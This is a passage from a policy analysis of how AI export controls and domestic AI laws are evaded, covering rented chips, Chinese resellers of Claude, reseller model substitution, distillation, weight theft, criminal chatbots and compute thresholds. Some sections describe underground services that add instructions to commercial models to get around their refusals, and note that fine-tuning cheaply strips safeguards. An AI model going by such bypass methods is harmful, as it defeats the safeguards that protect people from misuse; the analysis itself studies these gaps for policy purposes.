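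A company can also genuinely move its headquarters abroad. If Chinese founders set up in Singapore and no Chinese parent owns or controls the business, it may fall outside the rule.

In other cases the tenant is foreign but works for someone in China. BIS has tried to close this gap by again reading "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight, the limit also covers computing power for a customer that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to one. To apply this, a data centre would have to know what is in its tenants' own contracts. A reseller with 10,000 H100s that quietly passed on half of their computing power would supply 5,000 H100e.

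The first two rows below follow from the threshold, and the others are examples. All assume 400 trillion operations per second from each H100.

| How a Chinese company rents | H100e | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| From one data centre, just below the threshold | 757 | 380 days |
| From ten unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold | 7,570 | 380 days at any one site, or 38 days if pooled without loss |
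| Through a reseller that passes on half of 10,000 H100s | 5,000 | 58 days |
| Through a front company that leases 10,000 H100s | 10,000 | 29 days |
| Through a front company with a lease as large as Oracle's to Tencent | 100,000 | 3 days |

A company training on the scale of the last three rows would have to deceive the operator only until the run ends, which may be before the operator next reviews its customers. The 90-day period for existing services also allows large runs without any deception. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, some 30 times the EU threshold.

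The exemption for recommender systems is another possible gap, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. A company that declared 20,000 H100s for recommendations but used them for something else a tenth of the time would gain the equivalent of 2,000 H100s running full time. This would break the condition that the chips be used only for recommendations, but no one could detect it from a report filed online.

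The largest gap on paper is in the United States. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in an American data centre has not been exported. The National Law Review observes that the rule, by its terms, therefore doesn't cover computing power rented from such a data centre, and it sets no limit in H100e there. The Remote Access Security Act might have covered these rentals, since Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes it as covering foreign persons' remote access to any item under the export regulations. US authorities can at least investigate American data centres more easily than Malaysian ones.

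### Are rented chips safer than smuggled ones?

The US government can't see or recover smuggled chips, but rented chips stay in a known building, run by an operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia and can close the customer's account. The customer keeps paying but never owns the chips. Renting also reduces demand for smuggling. The National Law Review asks why anyone would divert chips into China while selling their computing power to China appeared to be legal.

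BIS objects that renting AI chips abroad still gives the customer the capability. The agency lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible uses of models trained or run on such chips, and a model trained in Johor is as useful for these purposes as one trained in the customer's own country.

The protection gained from being able to close an account depends on how the customer uses the chips. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips needs them every day, so closing its account stops the service until the company finds other chips. A company that has finished training a model already has the weights and can run them on its own chips, so closing its account does not recover the model. The argument for allowing rentals is therefore much stronger for running models than for training them. The threshold doesn't distinguish between the two uses, but BIS could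 when it decides on licences.

Someone must also be willing to close the account, and the operator answers first to the law of the country where it does business. The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further chip controls. Malaysia has begun to collect information that would help. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official could use both figures to spot a data centre that imported 10,000 processors but uses enough electricity for only 2,000. The official would also need the customer list to learn who is renting the processors.

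## Can users and rivals get access to models they are barred from?

A programmer in Shanghai doesn't need a chip or a data centre to use Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, because Anthropic runs the model on computers it controls and sends back only the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, don't sell access in China, but they recognise customers mainly by their accounts, payment cards and internet addresses, and a middleman can supply all three.

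### Transfer stations

Chinese developers call such a middleman a transfer station (中转站). It runs a server outside China that receives a customer's request, forwards it to the model's maker under another account and returns the answer. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) describes a chain of specialists behind these services. Some collect accounts, others handle payments, and small resellers buy access wholesale. If the maker closes an account, the station switches to another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

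Much of this market is black, although journalists usually call it gray. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but most stations do neither. According to Qian, small operators usually go unpunished, while larger ones run more risk.

In China, banned chips cost several times the American price, but banned models cost less than they do in the United States. A station typically charges one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, the word fragments by which makers bill customers. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86 per cent. A smuggler must pay for every server, whereas a station can get some of its supply for almost nothing by pooling free trials, unused quotas and discounts, or by splitting a flat-rate subscription among several users. Some of the supply is bought with stolen credit cards or with payments that the buyer later reverses,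 according to Willison (2026), which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard.

Stations may also sell their customers' data. Every request and answer passes through the station's server, and a long programming session makes good training material for another model. Several Chinese developers say the real profit comes from selling logs of these exchanges, but Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically.

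Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Sellers can respond by using forgeries or paying people in poorer countries to pass the check. In an earlier black market for iris scans, a scan sold for under $30. At that price, a verified identity for Claude would add less than 15 per cent to the first month of a $200 subscription and nothing after that, unless Anthropic closed the account. People who sell their identities may lose more than buyers spend, because criminals can reuse their faces to open bank accounts or take out loans.

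Nobody has measured the size of the market. One occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing said six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar services, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) reported in October that the trade had grown quickly. Qian points out that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. A large trade routed through the city could explain this, but so could Singapore's status as a rich technology centre, where many people would use Claude anyway.

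Use by scientists is better measured. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 92 papers from two AI conferences in 2024 with published code that called a language model over the internet. In 21 of them, the code used an unofficial reseller. The researchers then traced the resellers' addresses through other public code and identified 17 services in 187 papers, many by authors at Chinese institutions. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the study came out.

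### Do buyers get the model they pay for?

A buyer sees only the answers, so a reseller can promise an expensive model and use a cheap one. Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, sent questions to each, and compared the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 offers, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. When the researchers tested the method on services whose real model they knew, it was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3 per cent of the time. Error alone is therefore very unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches.

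The method is less convincing when it identifies which model a reseller used instead. The supposed GPT-5 sold by two of the resellers matched GLM-4-9B, a small, freely available Chinese model. Yet both resellers' versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest, which such a small model could hardly do. The resellers may have used a stronger substitute that wasn't in the comparison set, or sent only some requests to a cheap model.

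A genuine model can also perform worse through a reseller. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent through Google to about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by reducing how much the model reasons before answering.

A second audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered more services and newer models. It tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that didn't. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and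 quality, but with 24 offers they could easily have missed one.

Wu and colleagues also found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. On a 2,000-token request, an extra 4,200 tokens would triple the input charge and cancel a two-thirds discount. The researchers could confirm from the account balance that one of the five charged for the extra tokens. Four resellers returned commands for outside software even though the request had forbidden them, but the researchers found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of reseller and model had switched between passing and failing.

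These resellers had English websites and took credit cards or PayPal, so they may be more reputable than the stations Chinese developers use. Still, buyers can't rely on getting the model they ordered. A programmer who notices bad answers can switch to another reseller, but a scientist may unknowingly publish results about the wrong model.

Resale also weakens the makers' safety checks. When a dangerous request comes through a station, the maker sees the station's account and address instead of the customer's. Qian argues that a terrorist could use the same route as a Chinese programmer, and that banning an account would not stop either of them for long.

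### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Governments sometimes block services that their makers are willing to provide. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. Because the ban began suddenly, economists could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept their access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They compared the change in Italian users' output after the ban with the change among users in the other two countries. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected all three countries alike.

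On the first two working days of the ban, the chance that an Italian programmer would release a finished piece of software fell by about half. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it was gone over the next three working days. Broader measures of their output showed no significant change. On a normal day only about 2.4 per cent of these users released anything, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points.

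Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which examined over 36,000 users, added Spain and used different measures of output. It found no significant fall overall. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down, though most of the evidence for higher output weakens after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week. The three studies leave the ban's effect on programmers' work unsettled.

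The evidence that people tried to get around the ban is stronger. Many turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point index than the economists would have expected from other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches, which ended when the ban did.

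Not everyone who searches for a VPN uses one, and nobody knows how many Italians got back into ChatGPT. Those who did had it easier than customers in China, since many already had accounts and could keep them. Other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, stayed legal. The studies show how quickly people look for a way around a short ban on one service, but not how many would keep doing so for years, or if every similar product were banned.

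### How distillation works

A rival laboratory may want a model's abilities for its own product instead of a subscription. It can get some of them through distillation, with the better model as the teacher and its own as the student:

1. The laboratory writes or collects many prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them.
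3. It discards bad answers. For code, it can run the program and keep only what works.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers token by token, which adjusts the student's weights until it answers in a similar way.

The laboratory can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and train the student to score higher. None of this is suspicious in itself, because developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

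DeepSeek measured how much a model gains from a teacher by using its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest after DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The same starting model reached only 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without a teacher.

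Distillation works less well for broad knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had hardly improved on tests that the copied answers didn't cover. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. A laboratory therefore needs a strong base model of its own, to which distillation can add particular skills. Distillation doesn't reveal the original model's weights or training methods, and the laboratory still needs chips to run the resulting model.

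The training itself can be cheap. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so if DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would need:

6 × 32 billion weights × 4 billion tokens ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations

An eight-chip H100 server could do that in about three days. The compute used would be less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, not counting the much larger amount needed to train the base model.

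### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Coding, use of tools and computers |
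| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Almost four-fifths | Coding, use of tools |

That is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach without any plan to copy the model. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by comparing accounts and finding shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In a memo on 23 April, the White House similarly accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation.

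Anthropic describes its methods only in outline, so outsiders largely cannot check the attribution. Qian thinks most of the middlemen's customers are ordinary developers, students and companies, and that Anthropic and the White House misread the market by treating the middlemen as built for a few laboratories. Anthropic itself found a network that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. If stations do sell their logs, a laboratory could also train on Claude's answers without opening an account, so closing any accounts it did have would not stop it.

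People also disagree about how serious the offence is. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fake accounts and false locations clearly breaks Anthropic's terms. Learning from a competitor's product is harder to condemn in general, and AI companies have themselves trained models on other people's writing.

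The biggest uncertainty is how much the copying helped. Anthropic argues that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that export controls therefore work better than they seem to. It supports those controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The number of exchanges supports the claim better for MiniMax, which had 13 million, than for DeepSeek, whose 150,000 are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used in its own experiment with R1. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much they improved a model. A single programming task can take 50 exchanges, at which rate MiniMax's 13 million would cover only 260,000 tasks, while a small set of well-chosen answers can improve a model a good deal. Testing this properly would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, which only the accused companies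 could do.

Anthropic also argues that distilling Claude at scale takes advanced chips, which would be another reason to restrict those chips. This is true of training by trial and error on tasks Claude has written, because the student model has to attempt each task many times, but much less true of training on saved answers, as the three-day calculation shows.

Distilled models may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A laboratory that wants useful answers has no reason to collect refusals, so the student doesn't learn when to refuse. Its developer can add safeguards afterwards, but Anthropic considers that unlikely.

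### Why stolen weights are different

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do at that moment. The maker can close a reseller's account or limit how many answers a distiller collects, but it has no control over a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The maker may not notice the theft, because its own copy is still there.

Chip controls can succeed even if some chips are smuggled, because buyers who get only a tenth of the chips they want are still short of the rest. But a single leak is enough to defeat controls on a model's weights, because people can copy the leaked files any number of times. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already made.

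Running a stolen model still takes chips, but perhaps not many. One of the B300 servers on sale in Shenzhen has about 2.3 terabytes of memory on its eight chips, so it could barely hold a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights and answer a few users at a time. A handful of these servers could be enough for a government that wanted the model for one secret project, but a company serving millions of customers would need thousands, so chip controls would still hold it back. The stolen model will also become outdated, and the thief will find it hard to produce the next version without the training data, the code and the people who built the original.

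The United States briefly had an export control on model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS removed this control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. The change matters more to law-abiding companies than to thieves, because a company would have needed a licence to run its model in a foreign data centre, while a hacker would have ignored the requirement. Hacking and stealing trade secrets remain crimes. To prevent theft, developers have to secure their own computers and monitor the employees who can access the weights.

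### Chatbots sold for crime

Closed models refuse many requests from criminals, so since 2023 sellers on underground forums have advertised chatbots that will write malicious software or fraudulent emails. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 of these services and projects and found only eight underlying models. Some operators used open models without safeguards, while others sent customers' requests to ordinary commercial models with added instructions meant to get around the refusals. A name such as WormGPT therefore doesn't necessarily mean that criminals have built a powerful model of their own. Quality varied widely between services and between tasks, so a chatbot that wrote convincing emails might produce code that didn't work.

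A seller of this second type is a reseller that depends on the company whose rules it breaks. If that company closes the seller's account or improves its model's refusals, the product stops working until the seller finds another account or another way around the refusals. A seller who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, doesn't have this problem, but customers can download the same model for free and retrain it themselves to stop refusing.

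Open-weight models therefore leave underground sellers with two kinds of customer. Some lack the skill or hardware to run a model themselves and will pay for convenience. Others need abilities that only the best closed models have, so a stolen account or a transfer station is more useful to them than an underground chatbot. Each time a developer publishes a stronger open model, the second group shrinks, and a ban on access to closed models keeps fewer abilities out of reach.

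## Can AI developers escape domestic rules?

Domestic AI laws place duties on the companies that develop models, and rely on those companies being easier to locate than the people who resell access to them. Anthropic, for example, has offices, staff, investors and a bank, whereas people who resell access to Claude in China can close one account and open another.

A developer can still try to escape domestic rules by keeping its models below a compute threshold, moving away, withholding a product, releasing a model so that others carry the duties, or hiding what it has done. Much of this is lawful avoidance, such as training a smaller model or not selling a large one in Europe. It becomes evasion when the developer trains a model above the threshold and lies about it. Regulators can punish evasion under existing law, but they usually have to change the law to stop avoidance.

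### The thresholds and how to estimate training compute

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use compute thresholds. Above the EU threshold, developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The American laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and test results and to report incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies ways to check their claims.

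| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Company size | No minimum | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

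A developer can estimate a language model's training compute before it starts:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

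6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is 63 per cent of the European threshold and about 6 per cent of the American one. The same model would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 240 trillion. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would need 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens.

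### Staying below the threshold

A developer that stops at 9 × 10^24 operations has none of the EU's extra duties. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it stopped to avoid those duties or because it ran out of money. It still has basic duties, such as publishing a summary of its training data, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a much lower threshold for them, 10^23 operations.

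It is less clear how much ability the developer gives up by stopping, because training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. The Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. Distillation lets a small model benefit from computation that somebody else used on a large one, as DeepSeek's experiment with R1 showed.

A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the state's original law covered models distilled from frontier models as well as the frontier models themselves. But the state dropped that clause in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), so a distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run as work on the same model,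 and mentions distillation in this context. A company that distils its own large model therefore arguably can't escape the EU's duties for the small one, but a rival that distils the same model has a better chance of escaping them because it starts with a model of its own.

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, also weakens the link between training compute and ability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that many thresholds written before developers used this method on a large scale would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. The American laws now count the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and the EU counts cumulative training compute. But the total can still understate a model's ability if an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds more ability than one spent on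 the main training run.

These laws count only the computation used to train a model, not the computation it uses to answer a question. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning first takes about 100 times as many operations and may let the model solve much harder problems, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

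Better algorithms have a similar effect. Ball estimates that their efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year. Taken literally, this means developers could use 10^25 operations to match a model that needed 5 × 10^25 a year earlier.

The EU threshold catches more models as developers spend more on training. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. A higher threshold would also exempt developers who build capable models with less computation.

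The EU can reach such developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California's law includes no such power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

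A developer can't avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run into stages, because the compute from all the stages is added together. In the EU, this includes stages done by a contractor, since work done on the developer's behalf counts as its own. The rules leave a gap when a second, independent company continues the training. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and releases it, and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The total is about 1.2 × 10^25, but neither company passes a threshold. Under the Commission's test, the second company is responsible for the new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10^24. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the second company had changed the model enough to be responsible for it.

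### Moving away or withholding a product

Moving its headquarters does little to help a developer escape domestic rules. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. The reach of California's law is less clear. Cooley notes that it has no express territorial limit, but that Californian courts generally presume state laws don't apply elsewhere, so a company that trained its models in Texas might be able to argue that the law doesn't cover them.

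To escape the EU's rules, a developer has to give up its European customers as well. Selling them a finished service instead of the model doesn't avoid the rules, because the Commission considers a model to be on the market if the developer uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product sold to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU.

AI companies have threatened to leave over regulation more often than they have left. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which was still being negotiated. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because of the technology industry's objections, according to Broadband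 Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A threat to leave may therefore have more influence while a law is being negotiated than after it has passed.

Companies have withheld individual products from the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, months later than elsewhere, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU and blamed the bloc's competition rules. That year Meta refused to license its new image-processing Llama models to people and companies based in the EU, and complained of unpredictable regulation. These decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and data protection and competition law played a larger part in them. They are good evidence that large companies will withhold a product from 450 million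 people, but not that they will do so to escape the AI Act.

Staying out of the EU market permanently would be expensive. A large developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose that fifth every year, while the maximum fine for a violation is 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Withholding makes more sense for a single risky product, or for a company with few European customers.

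Companies that refuse to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice have the same legal duties as those that sign. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta signed nothing, so it has to find its own way to prove that it complies.

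### Letting others carry the duties

In the EU, publishing a model's weights usually doesn't make the people who use the model responsible for it. The developer remains the provider, the legal term for the company responsible for a model, even if another company hosts the files. Open-source developers don't have to write technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but the Commission grants this exemption only to models without systemic risk. A company also can't claim the exemption if it bans commercial use or charges its largest users.

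A developer can shift its duties to another company by formally excluding the EU. Suppose an American company publishes a model under a licence that clearly forbids its use on the EU market, and a Canadian company builds the model into an app and sells the app in Germany. The Commission would treat the Canadian company as the model's provider. That company would have to summarise training data it has never seen, so a careful business would choose another model, but a careless one might sell the app anyway. Its German users would then have the model even though no one had met the duties.

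Modified models are a bigger gap in the rules. If a company doesn't know how much compute went into a model with systemic risk, the Commission's test lets it add up to 3.3 × 10^24 operations before it becomes the provider of the modified version. About 1,070 H100s, each running at 400 trillion operations per second, would take 90 days to perform that many. Ball notes that removing a model's safeguards often takes very little computation, so someone could do this and publish the result while staying far below the limit. The original developer has to consider such misuse before it releases the weights, but it can't monitor every copy afterwards.

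California's definitions produce a similar result. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts both the original training run and later modifications towards a model's total computing power. But the law places duties on a "frontier developer", who must have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold for a frontier model. A start-up that slightly modifies somebody else's frontier model hasn't used that much, so it doesn't seem to be a frontier developer, even though its product is a frontier model under the law.

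### Concealing a model

A developer's remaining option is to lie to regulators, who depend heavily on developers' own figures. An EU developer must estimate its training compute before the main run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 operations. It reports the number to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. If it fails to report, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company.

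The Commission can act against a developer that understates its training compute only if it finds out, and small understatements are the hardest to detect. An outside expert who knew roughly how many chips a company had could challenge a claim of 9 × 10^24 operations if the true figure were 5 × 10^25, but probably not if it were 1.1 × 10^25. A model's abilities can also expose a false claim. If it performs as well as the best models on the market, customers and competitors will notice, and the Commission can test it. A developer can more easily hide a model that it uses only for its own research. California therefore requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

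Employees are most likely to know whether a developer is breaking the rules. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool that the EU has set up for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain about its developer, though not anonymously.

American protection for whistleblowers is weaker. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An accountant who pays for the chips might know the true size of a training run and still fall outside this group.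 New York removed the whistleblower section from its RAISE Act.

California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but it has to describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. An investigator with access to the company's files could therefore check later whether the redactions were justified.

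### Enforcement so far

The EU has had full powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and order changes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Losing access could cost a company more than a fine. An industry executive quoted by Help Net Security expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

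The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

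That count of 30 companies is the best available measure of non-compliance with a domestic AI law. The AI Office knew who the companies were and how to contact them. Some may not have been late, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Others may have been waiting to see whether anyone would enforce the rule.

California's attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case under SB 53 in its first year. This could mean that companies comply, that violations remain hidden or that the office has other priorities. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but publishing a safety plan is also inexpensive, so most large developers have little to gain from breaking the law.

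AI developers may gain more from weakening domestic rules than from evading them. When New York amended the RAISE Act, it dropped both a requirement for yearly independent audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws altogether.

### Would monitoring chips push AI underground?

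Regulators rely heavily on what developers tell them, but a small additional processor in each AI chip could examine the computations and flag forbidden uses. Ball acknowledges that this would work even for open-weight models, whose developers can't see how people use them. But he argues that the processor would be a security hole required by law, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing. People who objected could move to "a kind of underground market".

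Many buyers of unmonitored chips would have honest reasons. A law firm with confidential files or a company worried about industrial espionage might pay extra for one. Their demand would support dealers who also sold to criminals. Chips sold before a rule requiring monitors took effect would still work without them, and the market for these older chips would be gray or black depending on whether the law banned their use.

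Ball points out that people can already run sophisticated models on hardware they own and train modest ones on computers scattered around the world. His example of such training is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. His argument is therefore strong for running models and for small training runs, but INTELLECT-1 doesn't show that anyone could train a frontier model this way.

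Frontier developers would find it very hard to operate in secret. They need large data centres, and they depend on business customers who want contracts, investors who want audited accounts and researchers who can resign and talk. Ball himself argues much of this. He observes that few firms build frontier systems, which makes them relatively visible to regulators, and he proposes regulating the companies instead of individual models. A company like OpenAI would more likely challenge a monitoring rule in court than buy smuggled chips.

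Ball is thus right about individuals, small businesses and criminals, who need few chips and can hide them, and the reply is right about the leading developers. A medium-sized company could avoid the rule without hiding by renting unmonitored chips in another country, which might be legal.

Laws aimed at a few visible companies can cover a dangerous ability when it first appears, but they become less effective as smaller developers acquire it. Ball expects an ability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 H100s now would need the equivalent of 1,000 next year and 100 the year after, and 100 could fit in an ordinary server room. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further laws.

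## How did earlier controls fare against black markets?

Governments tried to keep machines, chemicals and electronics from determined buyers long before they restricted AI chips. Five of these attempts are useful comparisons: Western limits on trade with the Soviet bloc, controls on uranium-enrichment equipment, the phase-out of gases that destroy the ozone layer, sanctions on electronics for Russia, and China's ban on Bitcoin mining. People evaded all five, yet some still achieved much of their purpose. The record is biased, though, because historians can only study evasion that somebody discovered.

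### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members agreed on lists of sensitive goods, but each country issued its own licences and policed its own companies. A Soviet buyer could therefore get restricted goods through a single careless member or a nearby neutral country. According to The Insider, an investigative news outlet, about a hundred companies in neutral Austria alone took part in schemes that declared components as bound for Yugoslavia but sent them to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union. Austria checked end users more carefully after American pressure, but loopholes remained.

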